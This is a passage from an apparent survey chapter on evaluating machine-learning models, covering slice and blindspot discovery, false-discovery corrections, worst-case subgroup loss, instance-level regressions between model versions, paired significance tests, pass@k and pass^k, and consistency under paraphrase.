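Real models probably have several failures at once, which makes the search harder. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares. For each network, they mislabelled every training picture of one to three kinds, so that it learned to fail on exactly those kinds. They then ran a similar experiment with real photographs.

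| Method | Planted failures found in generated pictures | Planted failures found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot themselves. All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the researchers relaxed the criteria for success there. The methods also found a smaller share of the failures when a network had more of them, often because they merged two failures into one cluster. A developer could then repair one failure without knowing about another, and the researchers cite work in which such repairs often made the other failures worse.

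### What people conclude from the clusters

A developer has to put a cluster into words before acting on it, for instance by collecting more photographs of stop signs in snow. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's descriptions were right. The 15 participants, all computer science students, looked at groups of 20 photographs containing the same type of object, with the model's mistakes marked. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes.

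The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on its photographs was at least 20 points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
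|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes could be due to chance. Several of the researchers had developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino. However, they found the matching photographs using CLIP, which Domino also uses to form its clusters, and this may have helped Domino a little.

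Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and the participants had no easy way to tell which. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from these two methods.

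Plumb and colleagues had already described how a coherent group can mislead. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees them will think the model can't recognise zebras when people are present. To avoid this mistake, a tester has to collect photographs of zebras with people whether or not the model gets them right.

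### Weak branches in a language-model benchmark

A benchmark for language models may test hundreds of skills, and a fixed set of categories can be too broad to locate a weakness or too narrow to be useful. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead arranges the items in a tree, with broad skills near the top and specific ones further down.

A language model first describes the skill that each item requires, without mentioning the item's details. A second program turns these descriptions into embeddings. A clustering program repeatedly divides the items into smaller groups with similar embeddings until every item has its own branch. The language model then summarises the skills in each group, working upwards from the items.

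To find weak branches, EvalTree applies a binomial test to each group. The test calculates how likely a score this low would be if the model's true accuracy equalled a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 60%, a model that gets 12 of 30 items right has a clear weakness, because the chance of 12 or fewer correct answers is about 2%. Getting 4 of 10 right is also 40% accuracy, but the chance of a score that low is about 17%.

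EvalTree reports a group only if its larger subdivisions are also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree keeps searching within algebra for the part where the model is weak. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

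Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods on MATH and on a set of real conversations with chatbots. They used part of each dataset to find weaknesses and the rest to check them. The models did worse on new items in the areas EvalTree identified than in those the other methods identified. EvalTree was also generally better at recovering ten weaknesses the researchers planted in simulated results.

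The researchers also generated new problems aimed at the weak skills of a small Llama model and trained the model on them. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they generated the same number of general mathematics problems for training.

A weak branch doesn't always indicate a flaw in the model. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of sensitive requests. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

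Several newer methods look for patterns across models or create new questions. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks from different benchmarks mainly by which models fail on them, and reports 25 groups. When the researchers shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times, the groups fitted the shuffled data much less well, so the pattern isn't just chance. But the groups are far from distinct, with a silhouette score of only 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means that clusters overlap.

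*ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to expose failures and then clusters those failures. It found more clusters for models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86), which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models fail in more varied ways. Clustering may also produce more clusters simply because there are more errors to group.

*GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to programs that locate objects in images, where a failure can depend on an object's position relative to others. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) brings a person back into the search. An algorithm picks out examples, and the person confirms whether each belongs to the failing subgroup. The researchers tested this approach on models that detect toxic comments.

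### False discoveries and fresh data

A search through thousands of subgroups will find some that look bad only by chance, and these false alarms can outnumber the real failures it finds. Suppose a program tests 1,000 subgroups and the model really fails on 20 of them. If the tests detect 80% of the real failures and have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 980 subgroups, the program will report about 16 real failures and 49 false alarms, so about three-quarters of the subgroups it reports will be false alarms.

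The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold for each subgroup is 0.005%. If a model's overall accuracy is 80%, a subgroup of 50 instances would then have to score 54% or lower to count as a failure, compared with 68% or lower in a single test, so the correction would miss many real failures.

Slice Finder uses a more flexible rule called α-investing. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and gains some back with each discovery. This works even when the number of tests isn't known in advance. Slice Finder tests subgroups defined by fewer attributes first and, among those with the same number of attributes, starts with the largest, because real problems are more likely to show up there.

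None of these corrections suits a method like Domino, which forms clusters around the model's errors instead of testing a list of subgroups. A tester can instead search for failing subgroups in one part of the data and check them on another. A subgroup that looked bad only by chance will usually look normal in the second part.

*SubROC* (2025) applies this idea to data with recorded attributes. It searches one part of the data for subgroups on which a model performs unusually well or badly. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random sets of instances from the other part, each with the subgroup's size and class balance. It then calculates how often a random set gives a result as extreme as the subgroup's, and corrects for the number of subgroups checked.

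EvalTree's results also need checking on fresh data, because it runs many binomial tests without correcting for their number. Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. When the researchers sorted new items into the existing tree, accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold, as expected if the weaknesses were real. But splitting the data leaves fewer instances for both the search and the check, which affects small subgroups most.

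### Measuring the worst-off without naming them

A tester may only need to know how badly a model could do on a subgroup of at least a certain size, whichever subgroup that is. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) estimate the highest average loss on any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the population.

They first choose a set of attributes, *Z*, such as age, race and medical history. The expected loss for people with attributes *Z* is μ(*Z*). The worst possible subgroup of size α consists of the people with the highest values of μ(*Z*), so the worst-case loss is simply the average over that worst-off fraction. It can also be written as a minimum over a single number η, which is easier to calculate:

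W(α) = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(*Z*) − η, 0) ]

Suppose a model reads ten patients' X-rays and gets two wrong. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the chance of an error.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
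| Result | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |

The average expected loss is 0.20. For α = 0.2, the worst-off patients are A and B, whose average is 0.50. The formula gives the same answer with η = 0.40, because only patient A's expected loss exceeds that value: 0.40 + (1/0.2) × (0.20/10) = 0.50. For α = 0.5, the average over patients A to E is 0.33.

The actual results can't replace the expected losses here. The worst 20% of the results are the two errors, A and E, which have an average loss of 1. Any model with at least two errors in ten would get the same score, however its errors were distributed.

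Expected losses can't be observed directly, so the researchers train a second model to predict them from *Z*, using separate instances from those they will evaluate. They then correct the estimate by comparing predicted and actual losses among the worst-off. In the example, the predictions for A and B imply one error in total, which matches the actual number, so the estimate stays at 0.50.

A tester who doesn't want to choose α can set a maximum acceptable loss and look for the smallest worst-off fraction whose loss stays within it. With a limit of 0.45, the worst-off 30% in the example would pass, with a loss of 0.43, but the worst-off 20% would not.

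Li, Namkoong and Xia applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. For the worst-off 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives at every subgroup size, so choosing it for its simplicity wouldn't disadvantage small subgroups.

They also compared four networks that identify land use in satellite images. On images from 2003 to 2013, all four were about 60% accurate, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A network based on CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss, and its advantage grew as α shrank. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based network was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others.

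Selecting by worst-case loss rather than average loss therefore identified the best network for later images. This is only one comparison of four networks, and earlier research had already suggested that CLIP performs well when the data changes.

Like worst-group accuracy, the result depends on what the tester thinks to include in *Z*. If *Z* contains only age and sex, the method will miss a failure on patients without chest drains. *Z* can include the image itself, but that makes the second model's prediction task much harder. Even an accurate worst-case loss doesn't show what the affected patients have in common, so a developer who wants to fix the problem still has to work that out.

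## Comparing two models instance by instance

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model with a higher average does at least as well on every input as the model it replaces. They compared five sizes of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT is now outdated, and even its large version is tiny by current standards, but the study deals with a problem that affects every instance-by-instance comparison of models.

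A BERT classifier first learns from a huge amount of general text (pretraining), then learns one task from labelled examples (fine-tuning). The main task here was MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

The obvious approach is to fine-tune one model of each size and look for instances that only the smaller one gets right. BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of the MultiNLI instances and better on 7%, a net gain of about 2.5 points. This does not necessarily mean that the larger model size caused the worse results on the 4.5%.

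But two copies of BERT-Base that differ only in their fine-tuning seed give different answers on about 8% of the instances, while their accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Gains and losses nearly balance, so up to about 4% of the instances go from right to wrong because of the seed alone, almost as many as the larger model appeared to lose. If the pretraining seeds differ as well, the copies disagree on nearly 11%. Average accuracy shows hardly any of this variation, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across the copies.

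### Separating losses from luck

Zhong and colleagues therefore compared instance accuracies instead of single predictions. They pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 50 models per size for every task. If 45 of the 50 small models get an instance right but only 20 of the large ones do, the instance's estimated accuracy is 0.9 for the small size and 0.4 for the large one.

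Chance still affects these estimates. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run aren't independent, so the strictest comparison combines each set of five into a single prediction, leaving ten independent results per size. If both sizes have a 50% chance of getting an instance right, the larger size will still appear worse by at least 0.4 in about 6% of such comparisons.

To estimate how many such flukes to expect, the researchers mixed the sizes. They put five small and five large models in one group, and the other five of each in a second group. The groups have the same make-up, so only chance can make one do better than the other on an instance. For any size of fall *t*, the following holds on average over the possible seeds:

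share of instances that really got worse ≥ (share that appear to fall by *t* or more) − (share that differ by *t* or more between the mixed groups, in the same direction)

The reason is that if an instance didn't really get worse, the mixed groups are at least as likely as the real comparison to show a fall of that size. The subtraction therefore removes at least as many false alarms as the real comparison contains. These are the results on MultiNLI for BERT-Mini, the smallest size, against BERT-Large:

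| Fall in instance accuracy | Mini against Large | Mixed groups | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 0.9 or more | 0.91% | under 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| 1.0 | 0.48% | under 0.0001% | 0.48% |

This MultiNLI test set has 9,815 instances, so 4.22% is about 414 instances, and chance would account for about 34 of them. At least 380 instances, or 3.87%, therefore got worse, even though mean accuracy rose by about 10 points. The true number is probably higher, because this threshold leaves out most instances whose accuracy fell only a little. But the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest bound, which they estimate could inflate the bound by up to a tenth.

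They repeated the comparison on two more tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting duplicate questions. Across all three tasks, BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Mini on at least 1% to 4% of the instances, even though its average accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher.

A more conventional method tests each instance separately and corrects for the number of tests. On the MultiNLI data, this gave a bound of only 1.9% for Mini against Large. For Base against Large, it gave zero, while the mixed-group method gave 1.2%. Ten results per size are rarely enough to prove anything about a single instance. The mixed-group method avoids this problem by estimating how many instances got worse without proving which ones.

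### When the label is wrong

Wrong labels can make a better model look worse on individual instances, just as they can make a model appear to fail on a subgroup. To see whether this explained their result, Zhong and colleagues examined instances that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong. For each task, one researcher judged the labels of 100 instances, about half from this group and half from the rest of the dataset, without knowing which were which.

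| Task and group | Label correct | Debatable | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, worse with size | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MultiNLI, the rest | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Film reviews, worse with size | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Film reviews, the rest | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| Duplicate questions, worse with size | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| Duplicate questions, the rest | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

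Bad labels are more common among the instances that got worse, but most of their labels are correct. Two-thirds of 0.91% is about 0.6%, or roughly 60 correctly labelled MultiNLI instances on which BERT-Large nearly always fails and BERT-Mini nearly always succeeds. This figure is rough because each row is based on only about 50 instances, but a second researcher repeated the check and reached the same conclusion. Neither researcher could see what these instances had in common.

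Bad labels matter more as models approach a perfect score, because a smaller share of the remaining errors are the model's own. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which developers had stopped using because models seemed to have mastered them. They gave every question to several language models and inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One maths problem, for instance, has ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in the next.

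The effect varied widely between benchmarks. Faulty questions and labels caused 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, which has somewhat harder ones. They caused 5% on the high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. A tester therefore can't tell without checking whether the remaining errors are due to bad labels.

Real failures remained after the cleaning. One question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" was. Most of the models, which were among the best available in January 2025, answered the pen instead of the coffee. By studying the remaining errors instead of blaming them on bad labels, the researchers found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time.

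This kind of cleaning can't find every fault. If every model's answer matches a wrong label, nobody inspects the question, and the wrong answers are still scored as correct.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The seed can also affect much more than a few scattered instances. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

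The researchers then used HANS, which tests whether models rely on a particular shortcut. In MultiNLI, if every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the second usually follows from the first. A model that relies on this pattern and ignores word order will wrongly accept that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the 100 copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, a difference barely visible in their MultiNLI scores.

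On MultiNLI itself, two copies chose the same label for 93.1% of the instances on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 instances and all were wrong on 526, some of which arguably have bad labels. On the remaining 28%, whether a copy was right depended at least partly on the seed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favours one of these models over another, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets. The models may behave very differently on other data.

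This differs from the chest-drain failure in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' X-ray model. Drains helped predict a collapsed lung in that test set, so one would expect every copy of the model to use them. With underspecification, some copies may not have the defect, but one can't tell which from the test score.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs weren't reliably the best on damaged ones. With milder damage, such as changed brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

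They found something similar in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type that wasn't in the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, but a significance test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation. A clinic with that camera could get a better or worse model depending on the random seed used in training.

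Larger language models still vary between random seeds despite having had more pretraining. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports significant variation, both in average scores and in agreement on individual instances, for pretrained language models fine-tuned on two standard collections of tasks.

### Answers lost in recent updates

Pretraining a current model ten times would cost too much for most researchers, so recent studies compare models that companies have already released. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answers correctly and the new one doesn't. The study covers six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in all six, by 4 to 29 points.

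Negative flips still occurred. After one update, a Qwen model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey. In five of the updates, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 of the 500 small programming tasks in MBPP, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Each model gave only one answer per question, though, so some of these flips may only reflect a near-tie between two answers.

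*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reduced the effect of this kind of luck by asking each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. It counted a question as reliably changed if the number of correct answers rose or fell by at least two.

| Update | Average accuracy | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

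The losses weren't spread evenly. Llama got worse at physics but better at law, while Qwen got worse at law but better at physics.

For an item of medium difficulty, a change of two answers is weak evidence of a real difference between versions. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering correctly, they will differ by at least two answers out of ten about half the time. Most of the Qwen changes are too large for chance to explain, since at least half of the changed items differ by nine or ten answers.

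Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many losses chance might produce. For Qwen the limit was 299 items, so the 254 observed losses were not significant on this test. For Llama the limit was 229, and the paper gives two counts, 206 (the 10.3% in the table) and 270, of which only 270 is above the limit. This may not be a good test of whether the losses are real, because swapping the two versions' results on an item turns a large loss into an equally large gain. The evidence for real losses is therefore fairly good for Qwen and weaker for Llama.

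Asking each question ten times doesn't remove the effect of randomness in training, because each version comes from a single training run. These studies therefore can't show whether the developers' changes caused the losses, or whether retraining the old version with a new seed would have caused just as many. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on the old model, since they lose those answers either way.

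Multiple-choice questions add another kind of luck, since a model may guess correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among *k* options. The expected share of items lost through guessing alone is then

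((1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − accuracy after)

On questions with four options, a model whose accuracy rises from 60% to 64% should still go from right to wrong on (0.40 / 3) × 0.36, or 4.8%, of the items through guessing, without forgetting anything. The researchers subtract this from the observed losses. The correction may be too large if a model tends to repeat the same guess when it doesn't know an answer.

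Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of a model and a further stage of training, such as training to follow instructions. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and usually smaller in larger models. They were worst for questions about culture and general knowledge. Gains elsewhere do little to offset these losses, since learning to solve equations doesn't help someone who needs the name of a president the model has forgotten. Some losses came from the format of the answers. For example, models trained heavily on code sometimes answered with a number when the test required a letter.

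Two recent studies compare models of different sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In 9,768 subtask comparisons between a model and one at least twice its size, the larger model did worse in only 326, or 3.3%. Subtask scores are averages too, so larger models could do worse on individual questions more often than this. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On these, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. Selecting problems where large models did badly probably exaggerates the gap, but the pattern appears in four model families, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

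### A paired test

Comparing two models question by question, as Miller recommends, also helps with the simpler problem of deciding which has the higher average. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, wanted to know whether a model had suffered when engineers made it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. They use a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Suppose that an old and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions:

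| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 770 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 170 |

The old model scores 81% and the new one 79%. The 940 questions on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to decide which is better, so the test ignores them. If the models were equally accurate, each of the other 60 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability that at least 40 of the 60 would go against the new model is

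Σ C(60, *i*) / 2⁶⁰, for *i* from 40 to 60

where C(60, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of 60. This comes to about 0.7%, which is strong evidence that the new model is worse. A test that treated the two scores as independent would give about 13%, and the developers might dismiss the difference as noise.

The same two scores could have come from models that disagreed on 200 questions, with 110 against the new model and 90 in its favour. The probability would then be about 9%.

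With this method, Kübler and colleagues showed that a compressed Llama model's fall of 0.79 points across several benchmarks was almost certainly real (p ≈ 0.00002). They also point out that the number of changed answers isn't a good measure of damage, because tiny rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware, even with deliberate randomness switched off. The effect on the average depends on whether more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

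For the same reason, the test won't detect losses offset by an equal number of gains. If an update makes 100 correct answers wrong and fixes 100 others, the test shows no difference, although the users who needed the first 100 are worse off.

Pairing works best when each model answers every question many times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, which has only 164 programming tasks. At about 50% accuracy, the difference between two models has to be 11 points to be significant if their scores are treated as independent, and about 8 points in a paired test. If the tester also averages many answers per question from each model, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

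Wang also applied the paired test to models that differed only in their training seed. These pairs were significantly different more often than expected by chance on one set of factual questions, but less often on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A significant result therefore shows that two particular models differ, but a developer would need several training runs of each model to credit the difference to a new design or training method.

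## Repeating and rewording the same question

Separately trained copies of a model can disagree, and a single copy may also change its answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. Two models with the same mean accuracy can differ greatly in how often their answers change in this way.

Suppose Model A has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever question it is. Model B always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. A tester who asks every question ten times gets these results:

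| | Mean accuracy | Questions right all ten times | Questions right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The 60% is 0.95¹⁰. Model A suits a programmer who can test ten attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works. Model B suits a shop whose customers keep asking how to get a refund, as long as refund questions aren't among the 5% it gets wrong.

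The two models differ only when the same question is repeated. Mean accuracy is enough to predict the results for someone who asks ten different questions picked at random. Either model has a 95% chance of answering each new question correctly, so that person has a 60% chance of getting ten right answers.

### pass@k and pass^k

Let *p* be a model's success rate on one question, meaning the share of tries it would get right in the long run. If the tries are independent, the chance that *k* tries all succeed is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging each of these over the questions gives two common measures:

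pass^k = average of *p*ᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

When *k* is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal mean accuracy. Researchers first used pass@k for programming tasks, where automatic tests can identify a working attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer.

Mean accuracy alone is not enough to calculate either measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three-quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its mean success rate is 35%. Calculating pass^4 from the mean gives 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, but the correct figure is 0.75 × 0.2⁴ + 0.25 × 0.8⁴,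 or 10.4%. Calculating pass@4 from the mean gives 82%, but the correct figure is 69%.

Uneven success rates always move the two measures in these directions. For a given mean accuracy, pass^k is lowest when every question has the same success rate. It is highest when the model solves each question either always or never, which makes pass^k equal to mean accuracy for any *k*. Even two tries per question give some idea of where a model falls between these extremes, because pass^2 minus the square of mean accuracy equals the variance of *p* across questions.

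In practice, a tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass^k from *c* successes in *n* tries. The obvious estimate, (*c*/*n*)ᵏ, is too high on average. Yao and colleagues instead use the share of all possible sets of *k* tries that contain only successes:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If a model answers a question correctly in 8 of 10 tries, its estimated pass^4, the chance that four tries all succeed, is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the 80% success rate to the fourth power gives 41%. A model that fails a question 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting it right 20 times out of 20, so a perfect record doesn't rule out occasional failures.

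Extra tries are also no substitute for extra questions. With *m* questions and *n* tries at each, the standard error of the mean is

√( (V + W/*n*) / *m* )

where V is the variance of *p* across questions and W is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). More tries shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 tries at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a mean of 48% with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too confident about how the agent would do on other tasks.

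A large *k* makes both measures crude. As *k* grows, pass@k comes to measure only whether the model has any chance of solving a task, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2025). Random guessing among four options gives a pass@20 of 99.7%. With a large *k*, pass^k counts only the questions that the model almost never gets wrong.

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes a curve that shows, for each success rate from 0 to 100%, the share of questions on which the model achieves at least that rate. The area under the curve equals mean accuracy. Model A's curve stays at 100% of questions up to a success rate of 95% and then drops to zero, while Model B's stays at 95% of questions at every success rate. The two curves have the same area but clearly different shapes.

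### Agents that have to succeed every time

In τ-bench, an agent works for an imaginary shop or airline and must follow its written rules. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. At the end, a program checks that the database contains the one correct outcome and that the agent told the customer everything they needed to know.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of the 115 shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all eight of eight tries, was just under 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had solved each task either always or never. So some tasks were much easier for GPT-4o than others, but there were also many that it solved on some tries and failed on others.

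Newer models do better but show the same kind of drop. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that one model succeeded on 81.6% of single tries at the shop tasks in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four tries, was 56.1%. It would have been 44% if every task had been equally hard.

The τ-bench figures also involve some rewording. Yao and colleagues switched off random word choice in the agent but left it on in the simulated customer, so the customer phrased the same request differently in each conversation. Much of the inconsistency they measured probably came from the agent reacting to these differences.

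The two measures can help explain a change in the mean. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model on 507 tasks in five business settings before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Mean success rose from about 52% to 61%. At pass@5 the difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally, without adding many new ones. The mean would have risen by the same amount if the model had instead learned to solve another 9% of the tasks and improved on none of the others.

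A model can be consistent without being reliable in this sense, because reliability also requires right answers. Model B is perfectly consistent on the 5% of questions it always gets wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning about patient records, therefore splits the cases on which a model gives the same verdict every time into those it always gets right (pass^k) and those it always gets wrong. A hospital that ran every case five times and trusted the unanimous verdicts would accept all the errors in the second group.

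Flaws in the test cause some consistent failures. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop conversations, they traced four to a typing error or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions. Repeating a task can't show whether the agent keeps failing because of such a flaw or because it is unable to do the task.

### From repeating to rewording

Ten runs of the same question all use the same wording, even when the model samples its answers randomly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share conditions, such as a prompt template, and that variation in a shared condition changes pass@k and pass^k even if average reliability stays the same. Real users don't all phrase a question the way the benchmark does, and a model might answer one phrasing correctly in all ten runs and another in none.

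Most tests of rewording build on two ideas from 2020. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to an existing test instance, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, if an edit changes a film review's description of the plot from "gripping" to "tedious", a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative should change its answer. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes invariance tests, which make edits that should not change the answer, such as replacing the name of the cinema.

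Paraphrasing a question is an invariance test, because the answer should stay the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues paraphrased random samples from two benchmarks of factual knowledge, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics, GSM8K and MATH-500. They gave every version to 13 models and switched off the models' random word choice, so that a change in the answer would come from the wording of the question.

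GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and three filters removed bad ones. The first discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original (measured against the shorter of the two). GPT-4.1-mini then checked that both versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, a separate model checked that each version logically implied the other.

The researchers compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the wordings. They also counted the questions where different wordings gave conflicting results. The table shows some of the more striking cases.

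| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Result changed | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
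| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

Average accuracy usually changed little, but the result changed on up to 23% of the questions, and up to 48% had conflicting results. For the larger Qwen model on TruthfulQA, accuracy stayed the same even though the result changed on nearly a quarter of the questions.

Bigger models were generally more consistent. In the Qwen-3 family, which ranges from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, consistency rose with size and when the models reasoned at length before answering. All 13 models are at least a generation old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

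### Which changes count

For the two factual benchmarks, the study labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A result can therefore change even if neither answer is correct, as when a model responds "I don't know" to one wording and gives a wrong answer to another.

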